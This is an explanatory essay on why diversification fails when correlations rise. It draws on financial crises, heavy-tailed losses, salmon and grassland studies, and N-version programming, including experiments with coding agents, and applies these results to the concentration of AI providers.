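So far the correlation ρ has been constant, but in practice it changes, and it can rise just when investors most need it to be low. If the correlation among four assets rises from 0.25 to 0.75 in a crisis, their effective number falls from 2.3 to 1.2, so they give little more protection than a single asset would.

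Some of the best-known evidence that correlations drift comes from the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a 2009 speech, Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, compared the returns of different hedge-fund strategies. Their average correlation rose from roughly zero at the turn of the century to about 0.35 by 2008. By the formula, ten such strategies would have gone from being equivalent to ten independent ones to being equivalent to 2.4. Across banks, insurers and hedge funds, the average correlation of cumulative returns was above 0.9 from 2004 to 2007.

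These figures mostly describe a slow convergence in good times, as firms copied whatever had recently been profitable. Haldane describes a faster mechanism in the crash itself. A bank that is short of cash sells assets, which pushes down their price. Other banks holding the same assets must then record a loss, and some of them have to sell as well. Two loan portfolios with no borrowers in common can lose value together because a bank that is short of cash owns both and sells both. Correlations measured in calm years don't capture this effect, because no banks were being forced to sell.

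A shortage of computing capacity could do something similar to AI providers. If one provider failed and its customers all switched to the others, the extra demand might overload working systems.

### Losses with no finite average

Diversification can also fail when correlations are zero, if the largest losses are big enough. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^(−α) for any *x* above 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more frequent extreme losses. One loss in 10,000 exceeds 100 when α is 2, compared with one in ten when α is ½. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of the losses observed so far never settles on a fixed value, because eventually a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined.

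Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, showed that diversifying reduces value at risk when risks are moderately heavy-tailed but increases it when they are extremely heavy-tailed.

Suppose the chance of losing more than some large amount *t* on a single risk is about *t*^(−α). Someone who holds 1/*n* of each of *n* independent risks of this kind has *n* chances of a disaster, but a single disaster must be *n* times as large for them to lose the same amount. Their chance of losing more than *t* is therefore about *n* × (*nt*)^(−α), which is *n*^(1 − α) times the chance for someone who holds one risk. Spreading makes a large loss less likely if α is greater than 1 and more likely if α is less than 1. With four risks, it cuts the chance to a quarter when α = 2 but doubles it when α = ½.

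For two risks with α = ½, the chance that their average exceeds *t* is exactly √(2*t* − 1)/*t*, and the chance that a single risk does is 1/√*t*. At *t* = 25, these are 28 and 20 per cent. The average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any threshold above 1, so no one who prefers smaller losses should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) extends this result to any number of independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with infinite mean.

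Real losses have an upper limit, since nobody can lose more than everything they have. Ibragimov and Walden argue in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that similar results still hold for limited losses, provided the range of possible losses is wide enough. The limit does restore some of the protection, because a person with a quarter of their wealth in each of four risks cannot lose all of it to one disaster, as they could with everything in one risk.

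In *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, Ibragimov and Walden find that diversification is still the best policy for moderately heavy-tailed risks even when they share common shocks, as long as investors can hold all the risks. It is still inferior for extremely heavy-tailed risks that share common shocks.

The conclusion is the opposite for gains. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading money over extremely heavy-tailed profits makes a large total profit more likely, so even an investor who doesn't mind risk should diversify. The argument for diversity in AI can therefore differ between developing the technology and deploying it. It makes sense to fund many research ideas if a few may turn out to be worth more than all the rest together. But running many systems that are each dangerous on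 their own could be a mistake if a few accidents could do more damage than all the others combined, even if each system has only a small share of the users.

It is uncertain whether AI accidents have such a heavy tail, because estimating α requires records of extreme losses, and the accidents people fear most have not happened.

### Safer firms in a more uniform system

The portfolio formula describes one investor. If all investors follow it in the same way, they end up with the same portfolio. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) argued that this makes each bank less likely to fail but makes it more likely that they all fail together.

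Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, restate Wagner's model with explicit formulas. Two banks each own one asset. The assets are independent, and each is equally likely to have any value from 0 to *s*. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than *d*. If the banks do not diversify, each fails with probability *d*/*s*, and both fail with probability *d*²/*s*². If they swap half their holdings, both own the same mixture. That mixture is worth less than *d* when the two assets together are worth less than 2*d*, which has a probability of 2*d*²/*s*² as long as 2*d* is no more than *s*. Each bank now fails less often, but joint failure is twice as likely. With *d* at a tenth of *s*, the results are:

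| Share swapped | A given bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| A fifth | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Half | 2% | never | 2% |

Swapping a fifth gives each bank most of the available safety for a quarter of the increase in joint failure. The best choice depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than one. Of the three options in the table, swapping half has the lowest expected cost if a joint failure is less than 5 times as costly as a single one. Swapping a fifth is best between 5 and 57 times, and not swapping is best above 57. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) examines the same conflict between the holdings each bank would like and those that would best protect the system when extra weight is given to avoiding multiple failures.

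Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute its implications. The two banks together own the same assets before and after an equal swap, so the chance that their combined holdings fall below 2*d* does not change. Regulators who judge the system by its total losses therefore have no reason to discourage swapping. This argument is fair for money, since one bank's surplus can in principle cover another's shortfall. It is weaker where society needs at least one working institution, because a healthy bank can keep lending after the other has closed.

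The gap between individual and collective safety widens with more banks. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, consider *N* banks and *N* independent assets, each with a small chance ε of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank specialises in a different asset, all of them fail with probability ε^*N*. If every bank holds an equal mixture of all the assets, they are identical and fail together, with probability *N*^*N* ε^*N*/*N*!. With four banks and ε at 0.1, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but raises the chance that all four fail from 0.01 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

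Haldane and May thought that something like this had happened before 2007, when banks seeking to diversify ended up with similar assets, funding and methods of measuring risk. As tentative evidence, they noted that the five largest banks, whose assets had become more concentrated, were in much deeper trouble than the five largest hedge funds, but those institutions differed in many other ways. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports the physicist Neil Johnson's objection that nobody should base policy on a toy model or an analogy without rigorous statistical tests. The model establishes that safer institutions need not add up to a safer system, but not how much this contributed to the crash.

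Suppose that 300 firms depend on AI and that there are only three providers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The firms could each rely on one provider, with 100 firms per provider, or they could all sign contracts with all three. The effect of signing with all three depends on how many providers a firm needs at once.

| Arrangement | A given firm stops | All 300 stop together |
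|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses one provider | 10% | 0.1% |
| Each uses all three, and any one is enough | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Each uses all three, and needs two working | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If any one provider can do all of a firm's work, the contracts protect each firm without making a collapse of the whole system more likely. Wagner's conflict arises when a firm needs two of the three providers, perhaps because one alone lacks the capacity or because the firm acts only on answers that two models agree on. Each firm is then safer than it was with one provider, but a collapse of all 300 firms is 28 times as likely. In practice, it is therefore better for everyone if firms use extra providers as full backups than if they require models to agree.

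These calculations assume that the providers fail independently. If instead a common cause with a probability of 5 per cent accounts for half of each provider's risk, all 300 firms stop together with a probability of between 5 and 6 per cent under every arrangement in the table. Rearranging contracts cannot remove this risk, because there are still only three providers, all exposed to the same cause.

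Left to themselves, the firms may have little reason to change this. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a bank that becomes more like its rivals makes joint failure more likely for all of them, but ignores this effect when making its decisions. Banks may even prefer to fail together, since governments are more likely to rescue many at once. If one firm moved its work to a fourth AI provider, whose product was slightly worse but built differently, all 300 firms would be less likely to stop at the same time. The other 299 would share that benefit, but only the firm that switched would have to use the worse product.

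## Evidence from fisheries, grasslands and animal communities

Bristol Bay in Alaska provides the best-known field evidence for the portfolio effect. Several hundred populations of sockeye salmon spawn in the rivers and streams around the bay. *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues, 2010) used more than 50 years of return records to compare the real fishery with a hypothetical one in which all the fish belonged to a single uniform population. Annual returns to the hypothetical fishery would have varied 2.2 times as much, and it would have had to close about ten times as often. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that the real fishery closes once every 20 or 30 years, so one with a uniform population would have closed every two or three years.

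Closures increase more than variability does because they depend on the worst years. With returns that followed a bell curve, a shortfall that occurs one year in fifty would occur more often than one year in six if the standard deviation were 2.2 times as large.

The populations fluctuate differently partly because each has adapted to its own stretch of water. Science News reports detectable genetic differences between sockeye in streams less than a mile apart. According to InvestigateWest, young Bristol Bay sockeye also migrate to sea over months, so a short period of poor ocean conditions affects only some of them. Chinook salmon from California's Sacramento River, where hatcheries and dams have reduced genetic diversity, all leave within weeks.

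All this variety exists within one species. Schindler told Scientific American that measures of biodiversity focus almost entirely on species loss, although populations may be disappearing up to 1,000 times faster than species. The parallel in AI is variety among providers within one paradigm.

However, the protection is much smaller than the number of populations suggests. Dividing the standard deviation by 2.2 divides the variance by about 4.8, so several hundred sockeye populations steady the total about as well as five independent populations of equal size would. This is partly because the populations are correlated. Price (2021), in *Portfolio simplification*, notes that portfolio effects also depend on how evenly fish are spread among populations, and a few large runs can dominate the total.

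The comparison has two other limits. Schindler and colleagues had to calculate the variability of the uniform population because nobody has observed one. All the populations also feed in the same ocean, so they share a systematic risk that fifty years of records may not have captured.

Variety may also reduce reproduction in the short term. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied nine Bristol Bay sockeye populations whose fish differed in how long they spent in fresh water and at sea. Over one or two generations, the more varied populations produced fewer offspring per spawning fish. Over longer periods they produced more, and their growth was steadier throughout. The early loss resembles an insurance premium that is eventually recovered, but a manager who considered only the next generation would have chosen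 the more uniform fish.

### The same number of populations, less protection

The Snake River basin in Oregon, Washington and Idaho has many populations of Chinook salmon. In *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found that more than 90 per cent of these populations increasingly rose and fell together over 40 years. The Bristol Bay sockeye showed no systematic change in synchrony over the same period.

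A rise in correlation can reduce protection even when no population is lost, as with the hedge-fund strategies that Haldane compared. Moore and colleagues found this pattern for the Snake River in a simulation based on portfolio theory. Synchronisation reduced both the ratio of the fish's productivity to its variance and the benefit of having more populations.

Hatchery production and the number of large dams both grew as the Snake River populations became more alike. Moore and colleagues suggest that these changes made the fish and their habitats more uniform. This explanation is plausible, but the two changes happened together, so the trend alone is not enough to separate their effects or rule out another cause. The comparison with Alaska also involves different species in different rivers.

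The danger of relying on a count is clearer than the cause of the synchrony. Counting the Snake River's populations every year would not have revealed that they were becoming more synchronized. A count of AI providers could be equally misleading if the companies gradually adopted the same data and methods.

Fishers can also spread their risk across species. *The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery reduces catch and fishing income* describes an estuary where different fish thrive at different levels of salinity, so catches of one species can make up for a shortage of another. Fishers' incomes were even steadier than their catches, probably because the prices of different fish also moved at different times. But some of the stability may have come from one robust species rather than from variety, because the most important species in the catch, a mullet, tolerates a wide range of salinity.

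### What happens when researchers choose the species

Rivers with many salmon populations differ from other rivers in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of diversity. In grassland experiments, researchers control diversity by choosing how many species to sow in each plot and weeding out any others.

Hector, Hautier and colleagues (2010), in *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity through population asynchrony and overyielding*, analysed 480 such plots at eight European sites. Each plot contained between 1 and 32 species, and the researchers measured the plants' growth for three years. Each doubling of the number of species reduced the coefficient of variation of a plot's total growth by 5.2 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 9.3). It also raised the coefficient of variation of individual species by 11.1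 points.

Hector and colleagues tested three explanations, including asynchrony. They examined asynchrony only in two-species plots, because the average correlation between species tends towards zero in larger mixtures even when competition is strong. Pairs whose growth moved in opposite directions had steadier total growth.

Another was overyielding, in which a mixture produces more than the average of its species grown alone. Suppose that two grasses each average 2 tonnes alone with a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient of variation of 50 per cent. If the mixture averages 2.5 tonnes with the same standard deviation, the coefficient falls to 40 per cent. The harvest varies by the same number of tonnes around a higher average, so a bad year yields more. Plots with more overyielding were steadier, although this effect was not detectable in the two-species plots.

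Hector and colleagues found no evidence that plots were made steadier by the performance-enhancing effect in Yachi and Loreau's model, in which the most productive species take over and raise the average. The 18-year grassland experiment described earlier did show a gain from species taking over when conditions suited them, so Hector and colleagues' three-year study may have been too short to detect one. Three annual measurements are also very few for estimating a correlation between two species. Hector and colleagues could not determine how much of the asynchrony came from different responses to the weather and how much from competition. This matters because only different responses steadied the total in Loreau and de Mazancourt's simulation.

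### Drought and heat

Unusually wet or dry periods test insurance more severely than ordinary variation between years. In 2015 Forest Isbell and colleagues combined 46 grassland experiments to see how productivity changed during such periods. It changed by about 50 per cent in plots with one or two species, compared with about 25 per cent in plots with 16 to 32 species. The pattern held for moderate and extreme events, and for brief and prolonged ones.

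Halving the damage is a large benefit, but if species had responded independently, having sixteen times as many would have cut the variation to about a quarter of its original size. Diversity helped less than this because a drought affects every plant in a field.

The benefit was in resistance, meaning how little productivity changed during the event. According to *Biodiversity stabilizes ecosystems during climate extremes*, a release from UFZ, a German environmental research centre, the researchers had expected diverse plots to recover faster too. They did not, and a year later both diverse and less diverse plots had often returned to normal productivity or exceeded it. An experiment at five temperate and Mediterranean grassland sites had the opposite result. Researchers kept rain off the plots for 72 to 98 days, which reduced growth by 30 per cent. Greater species diversity did not improve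 resistance but did help recovery, mainly in less productive grasslands. Diversity therefore seems to help grasslands through extreme weather, but the evidence conflicts on whether it helps during the event or afterwards.

The effect of diversity also depends on the setting. In *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands but not forests*, Sasaki, Hoss and colleagues (2026) combined 75 experiments, 51 in grasslands and 24 in forests, that had run for 2 to 23 years. For each experiment, they compared the growth of the most diverse plots with what the same species would have produced alone. They divided the difference into complementarity, which is the gain when species use resources differently or help one another, and selection, which is the gain when the most productive species dominate.

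In dry grasslands, complementarity grew stronger in years with long spells without rain. In wetter grasslands, it weakened during such spells while selection grew stronger, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a few drought-tolerant species were sustaining growth. Mixtures helped in both places, but in the wetter grasslands much of the benefit seems to depend on including those few species.

Forests showed no clear change with aridity. This is weak evidence that diversity doesn't matter to them in a drought, because there were fewer forest experiments, many took measurements only every few years, and trees can react to a drought years later. The grassland result is also somewhat fragile. The interaction with aridity was only just statistically significant, and it appeared for the longest dry spell in a year but not for a broader measure of water balance or for the number of very hot days.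 The sample did not include the most arid grasslands, where the benefit may shrink again because few species can survive. Sasaki and colleagues also measured how much the plants grew during a drought and did not directly measure stability over time.

### Communities that nobody planted

The species in a natural community have survived the same local conditions and may have come to respond alike. In *Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities*, Gresse, Segrestin and colleagues (2026) followed 40 communities of annual plants in Israel for 13 years. The four sites ranged from near-desert with 110 millimetres of rain a year to Mediterranean land with 740. At each site, half of the communities grew in the open and half under shrubs.

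Gresse and colleagues separated the effect of the number of species from the effect of how differently they fluctuate, which the synchrony index φ combines. They started with the variability of a species of average abundance and multiplied it by three factors to get the variability of the whole community:

- The dominance factor is below 1 if the commonest species are unusually steady.
- The asynchrony factor is about 0.71 if species fluctuate independently, and lower if they tend to move in opposite directions.
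- The averaging factor measures how much further the total steadies because there are more species, or because they are more equally abundant, at a given level of asynchrony.

For eight equally abundant and equally variable species that fluctuate independently, the dominance factor is 1, the asynchrony factor is 0.71 and the averaging factor is 0.5, so the community varies about 35 per cent as much as one species. With two such species, the averaging factor is 1 and the community varies 71 per cent as much as one species.

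In the Israeli communities, dominance had little effect, with a factor between 0.8 and 1.02. Most of the effect came from asynchrony (0.6 to 0.8) and averaging (0.5 to 0.8). Averaging was strongest at the two intermediate sites, which had the most species, but asynchrony was about as strong in species-poor communities as in species-rich ones.

Gresse and colleagues regard this as a challenge to the insurance hypothesis. It challenges the common assumption that adding species makes it more likely that some will respond in opposite ways, but it doesn't challenge the simpler claim of statistical averaging. With only four sites, the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the number of species from that of other differences between the sites.

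At the wettest site Gresse and colleagues studied, two of the most common plants were a grass and a plantain. In the open, one tended to do well when the other did badly, but under shrubs about half a metre away, the two rose and fell together. Gresse and colleagues think the shrubs may have buffered the variation in rainfall that would otherwise have made the two species fare differently. Species that insure each other in one setting may not do so in another, so a list of species is not enough to tell how much insurance a community has.

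Animal populations appear to rise and fall together even more often. Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026), in *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities Worldwide*, assembled records of 124 communities of birds, mammals and reptiles, each covering 2 to 46 species and at least ten years. The average correlation between species was positive in about 84 per cent of the communities. It was rare for species to fluctuate in opposite directions and strongly steady the community's total. The researchers attribute the shared fluctuations mainly to the environment, as when a good year for one species is also good for its neighbours.

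Communities with more species were still steadier. Both findings fit the portfolio formula, in which adding parts reduces variability even when the parts mostly rise and fall together, though their correlation limits the reduction.

The measured effect was modest, with a community one standard deviation above average in number of species being about a fifth of a standard deviation above average in stability. In the main analysis, the average lifespan of the species had a larger effect than their number, presumably because populations of long-lived animals are less sensitive to a bad year. A community with few species can therefore be stable if the population of each species is stable.

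Picó and colleagues also found that the apparent role of synchrony depends on how ecologists measure it. The index φ falls as species are added, even if they fluctuate independently, so a study that uses it tends to find that richer communities are less synchronised. When they used a measure based on average correlation, richer communities were slightly more synchronised but still steadier. The records may also be biased towards synchrony. Scientists usually monitor similar animals together because one method can count them all, and similar animals are more likely to respond alike.

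### When extra species stop helping

A laboratory experiment shows that adding species can make a mixture less stable than expected from how each species responds alone. In *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026) grew five species of diatom, which are single-celled algae, alone and in mixtures of two, four and five. Some cultures warmed gradually from 17 to 23°C, some had daily swings of 3°C in each direction, and some had both. Control cultures stayed at 17°C.

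For each mixture, the researchers first predicted how total biomass would respond if every species reacted to the temperature as it did when alone. They subtracted the predicted stability from the observed stability. The difference, which they call the net biodiversity effect on stability, was positive overall. It was largest in mixtures of two species and smaller in mixtures of four or five. Under gradual warming, it became negative in the larger mixtures.

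The prediction already includes the benefit of averaging different responses, so the net effect measures how much interactions between species add to or subtract from that prediction. A mixture with a negative value can therefore still be more stable than a single species. Kunze and colleagues suggest that larger mixtures are more likely to contain fast-growing species that dominate in normal conditions but tolerate disturbance badly. Such a mixture has more growth to lose when the temperature changes.

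Stability depended heavily on which species were present. Under gradual warming, species that prefer high temperatures made mixtures more stable, and species that prefer low temperatures made them less stable. Under daily temperature swings, this pattern largely reversed. Kunze and colleagues also ran computer simulations. When all species preferred the same temperature, close to the average they experienced, the net effect was always positive and increased with the number of species. When their preferences differed and competition was strong, the net effect could be positive or negative.

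These simulations suggest that more varied responses are not always better. Variety raises the chance that some species will suit the new conditions, but also the chance that the currently dominant species will not. If the change is permanent, as with steady warming, species that do badly will not have another good year in which to recover.

Stability has several meanings, and they can conflict. Kunze and colleagues mainly measured the total departure from the undisturbed cultures over the whole experiment, but they also examined resistance and variation over time separately. In an earlier microbial experiment they cite, communities with more species were less resistant to warming but steadier over time. A claim that diversity makes a system more stable should therefore specify the kind of stability and the disturbance. The diatom evidence comes from one small laboratory system with only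 one possible five-species mixture, so its exact pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Counting parts and comparing their responses

Converting the fall in variability into an effective number of independent parts makes the field results easier to compare, although the conversion is rough because it assumes that the parts are equally large and equally variable. *Population dynamics of Pinfish in the eastern Gulf of Mexico (1998-2016)* adds to the salmon and dryland plant results by comparing groups of estuaries that contain the same species of small fish.

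| What varies | Parts | Fall in variability | Independent parts that would do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol Bay sockeye | Several hundred populations | 55% | 4.8 |
| Pinfish, all estuaries | 4 estuaries | 30% | 2.0 |
| Pinfish, northern estuaries | 2 estuaries | 26% | 1.8 |
| Pinfish, southern estuaries | 2 estuaries | 5% | 1.1 |
| Dryland plants, driest site, under shrubs | All annual species | 38% | 2.6 |
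| Dryland plants, wettest site, in the open | All annual species | 68% | 9.8 |

Mixtures in nature often remove between a third and two-thirds of the variability. This is a substantial benefit, but well short of what hundreds of parts would provide if they varied independently. The number of parts is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. For pinfish, two northern estuaries provide nearly as much stability as two independent ones would, while two southern estuaries provide hardly more than one.

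The grassland experiments provide rough evidence that two well-chosen species can reduce variability about as much as many chosen at random. Hector and colleagues estimate that going from one species to sixteen lowers the coefficient of variation by about 21 percentage points, while replacing two species that fluctuate in perfect step with two that fluctuate in exactly opposite directions lowers it by about 22. Both estimates are uncertain, and few real pairs are so perfectly matched or opposed.

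The number of species still matters because random averaging works even when nobody knows how each species will respond. This is a reason to keep many species when the next disturbance is unknown.

Most of this evidence concerns totals that fluctuate and recover. A poor salmon run in one river reduces the catch without destroying the other runs, and a dry year leaves seeds in the soil. The studies therefore support using mixtures against recurring, partly independent setbacks, but offer much less support for the claim that a mixture would prevent a single irreversible disaster.

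## Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers have long tried to insure software against mistakes by having several teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. All N versions run on the same input, and if their answers differ, the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two systems that each relied on a pair of programs. One controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and the other controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red whenever the two programs disagreed.

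If each version of a program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two versions both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson doubted that the failures would be unrelated, because people working separately on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. They tested whether the failures were unrelated in an experiment published in full in 1986.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

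Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that shared tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

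Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random cases. They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

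The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain the result. Experience did not prevent common faults either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several with other versions.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle at a given point equal to either 0 or 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

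About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, testing makes each program more reliable but leaves the programs with more similar weaknesses.

The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may protect less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

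### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of possible programmers whose version would fail on input *x*. If two randomly chosen programmers work separately, each version fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².

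The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Therefore

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the mean failure probability. The actual probability equals that square plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. Variance is never negative, so the versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

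Suppose θ is 0.5 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1 of all inputs. If the failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.01 of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, and the extra 0.04 is the variance of θ. When one version fails, the input must be from the fifth where θ is 0.5, so the chance that the other version also fails rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

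The correlation between the two versions' failures is 0.44. By the variance formula for portfolios, any number of such versions is equivalent to at most 2.25 independent ones. Each extra version still halves the chance that all of them fail, but an extra independent version would divide it by ten. Four versions all fail on 1.25% of inputs instead of 0.01%. The earlier common-cause calculation is more severe because a common cause brings down every system, which is equivalent to a θ of 1.

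Majority voting does even worse in this example. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 0.5, so the vote is wrong on 0.1 of all inputs, as often as a single version. If failures were independent, it would be wrong on only 0.028. When most programmers get the hard inputs wrong, voting increases the failure rate. For example, if θ is 0.8 on an eighth of inputs and 0 elsewhere, a single version fails on 0.1 of inputs, but a vote among three fails on 0.112.

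The formula also fits Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, so from the squared mean alone, we would expect a pair to fail together on about 0.5 tests in a million. The average pair failed together on about 13. Nearly all of the joint failures therefore come from the variance term.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and tests programs with little supervision. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from five systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. They used 23 models and asked each for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

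Of the 48 programs the agents wrote, 27 made no mistakes in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues also compared 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems and found that 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. In the most common mistake, a program computed the circle that passes through three points when it needed the smallest circle that contains them.

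Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent, model or language is not the same as using a fundamentally different method. Voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 tests on average and a majority vote among three failed on 131. However, one unusually bad program caused more than half of the failures behind the single-program average. Much of the benefit of voting was protection against that program, much as a second supplier protects a hospital when the first delivers a bad product.

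The same pattern appears across a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five versions raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five versions came from the same model, the figure was only 24 per cent.

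Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. A second provider therefore gives some protection, but perhaps the least on unusual inputs, where people most want a backup.

### A different method can have different hard cases

Two versions do not have to come from the same method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that programmers develop in different ways. Let θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*) be the chances that input *x* defeats a version made by method A and one made by method B. The same reasoning as before gives

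P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because covariance can be negative, two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method has a θ of 0.5 on its own hard fifth of inputs and 0 elsewhere. The chance of a joint failure then depends on how far the two hard fifths overlap:

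| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 20% (the same fifth) | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.025 |
| 4% | 0.01, as under independence |
| None | 0 |

This is the best theoretical reason to want a second paradigm as well as a second provider. If two companies train similar neural networks on similar data, similar inputs will probably be hard for both networks, so adding the second is like drawing another version from the same θ. A system from another paradigm may have a different θ. In this example, four systems from one paradigm all fail on 0.0125 of inputs. Two systems from different paradigms would fail together on a smaller share if fewer than a quarter of one paradigm's hard inputs were also hard for the other.

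The alternative also has to be reliable enough. If a rule-based program failed at random on half of all inputs, it and a deep-learning system would fail together on 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of inputs. That is no better than adding a second deep-learning provider, even though the rule-based program has none of deep learning's particular weaknesses.

Littlewood and Miller found that different design decisions make different behaviour likely, but they do not guarantee it. Some inputs are inherently hard. If a medical record omits the decisive symptom, a neural network and a rule-based program may both reach the wrong diagnosis. The two may also share a source of error, such as a mistaken textbook that supplied the program's rules and some of the network's training data.

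Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish between differences in how people build programs, in the programs themselves, and in how the programs fail. Safety depends on the last of these. The paper reports that civil aviation guidelines let companies use diverse software in place of some other safety measures, but required them to demonstrate the specific benefits they claimed.

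Airbus and Boeing disagreed about whether diverse software was worthwhile. Airbus used it in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. Keeping teams apart can therefore make their programs more varied, but it can also make a mistake in their shared requirements more likely to go unnoticed. Both companies did use more than one type of processor.

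Testing can show how much two methods' failures overlap only if failures are common enough to observe. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 46,000 tests without a failure are needed for 99 per cent confidence that a safety system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. By the same reasoning, showing with the same confidence that two AI systems fail together no more often than that would take about 46,000 inputs without a joint failure. The test inputs would also have to resemble those the systems will meet in use, which is difficult to arrange if the second system is meant to insure against unfamiliar conditions.

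Testing cannot feasibly show that a failure is extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently at that level of reliability. A claim that a second paradigm would prevent a rare AI disaster must therefore rest mainly on an explanation of why the two paradigms would fail in different circumstances.

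### What AI providers have in common

AI companies have much more in common than Eckhardt and Lee's programmers, who shared only the task. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the factors that could have made their agents' failures more alike. Much of the text used to train language models comes from the same public web pages, so a widespread error can enter many models even if the companies have no contact with each other.

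Companies can also train a model on another model's outputs. This can save them the cost of having people write the examples, but the new model may copy the older one's mistakes along with its skills.

Hardware is another possible common cause. Littlewood and colleagues note that design faults in processors are common and that engineers therefore often use different processors in systems that need to tolerate faults. Many AI companies buy chips from Nvidia, so a serious fault in one of its designs, or an interruption in supply, could affect several of them. Many companies also use the same open-source software libraries, such as PyTorch, to build and train neural networks, and a security hole in one of these libraries could expose all of their systems at once.

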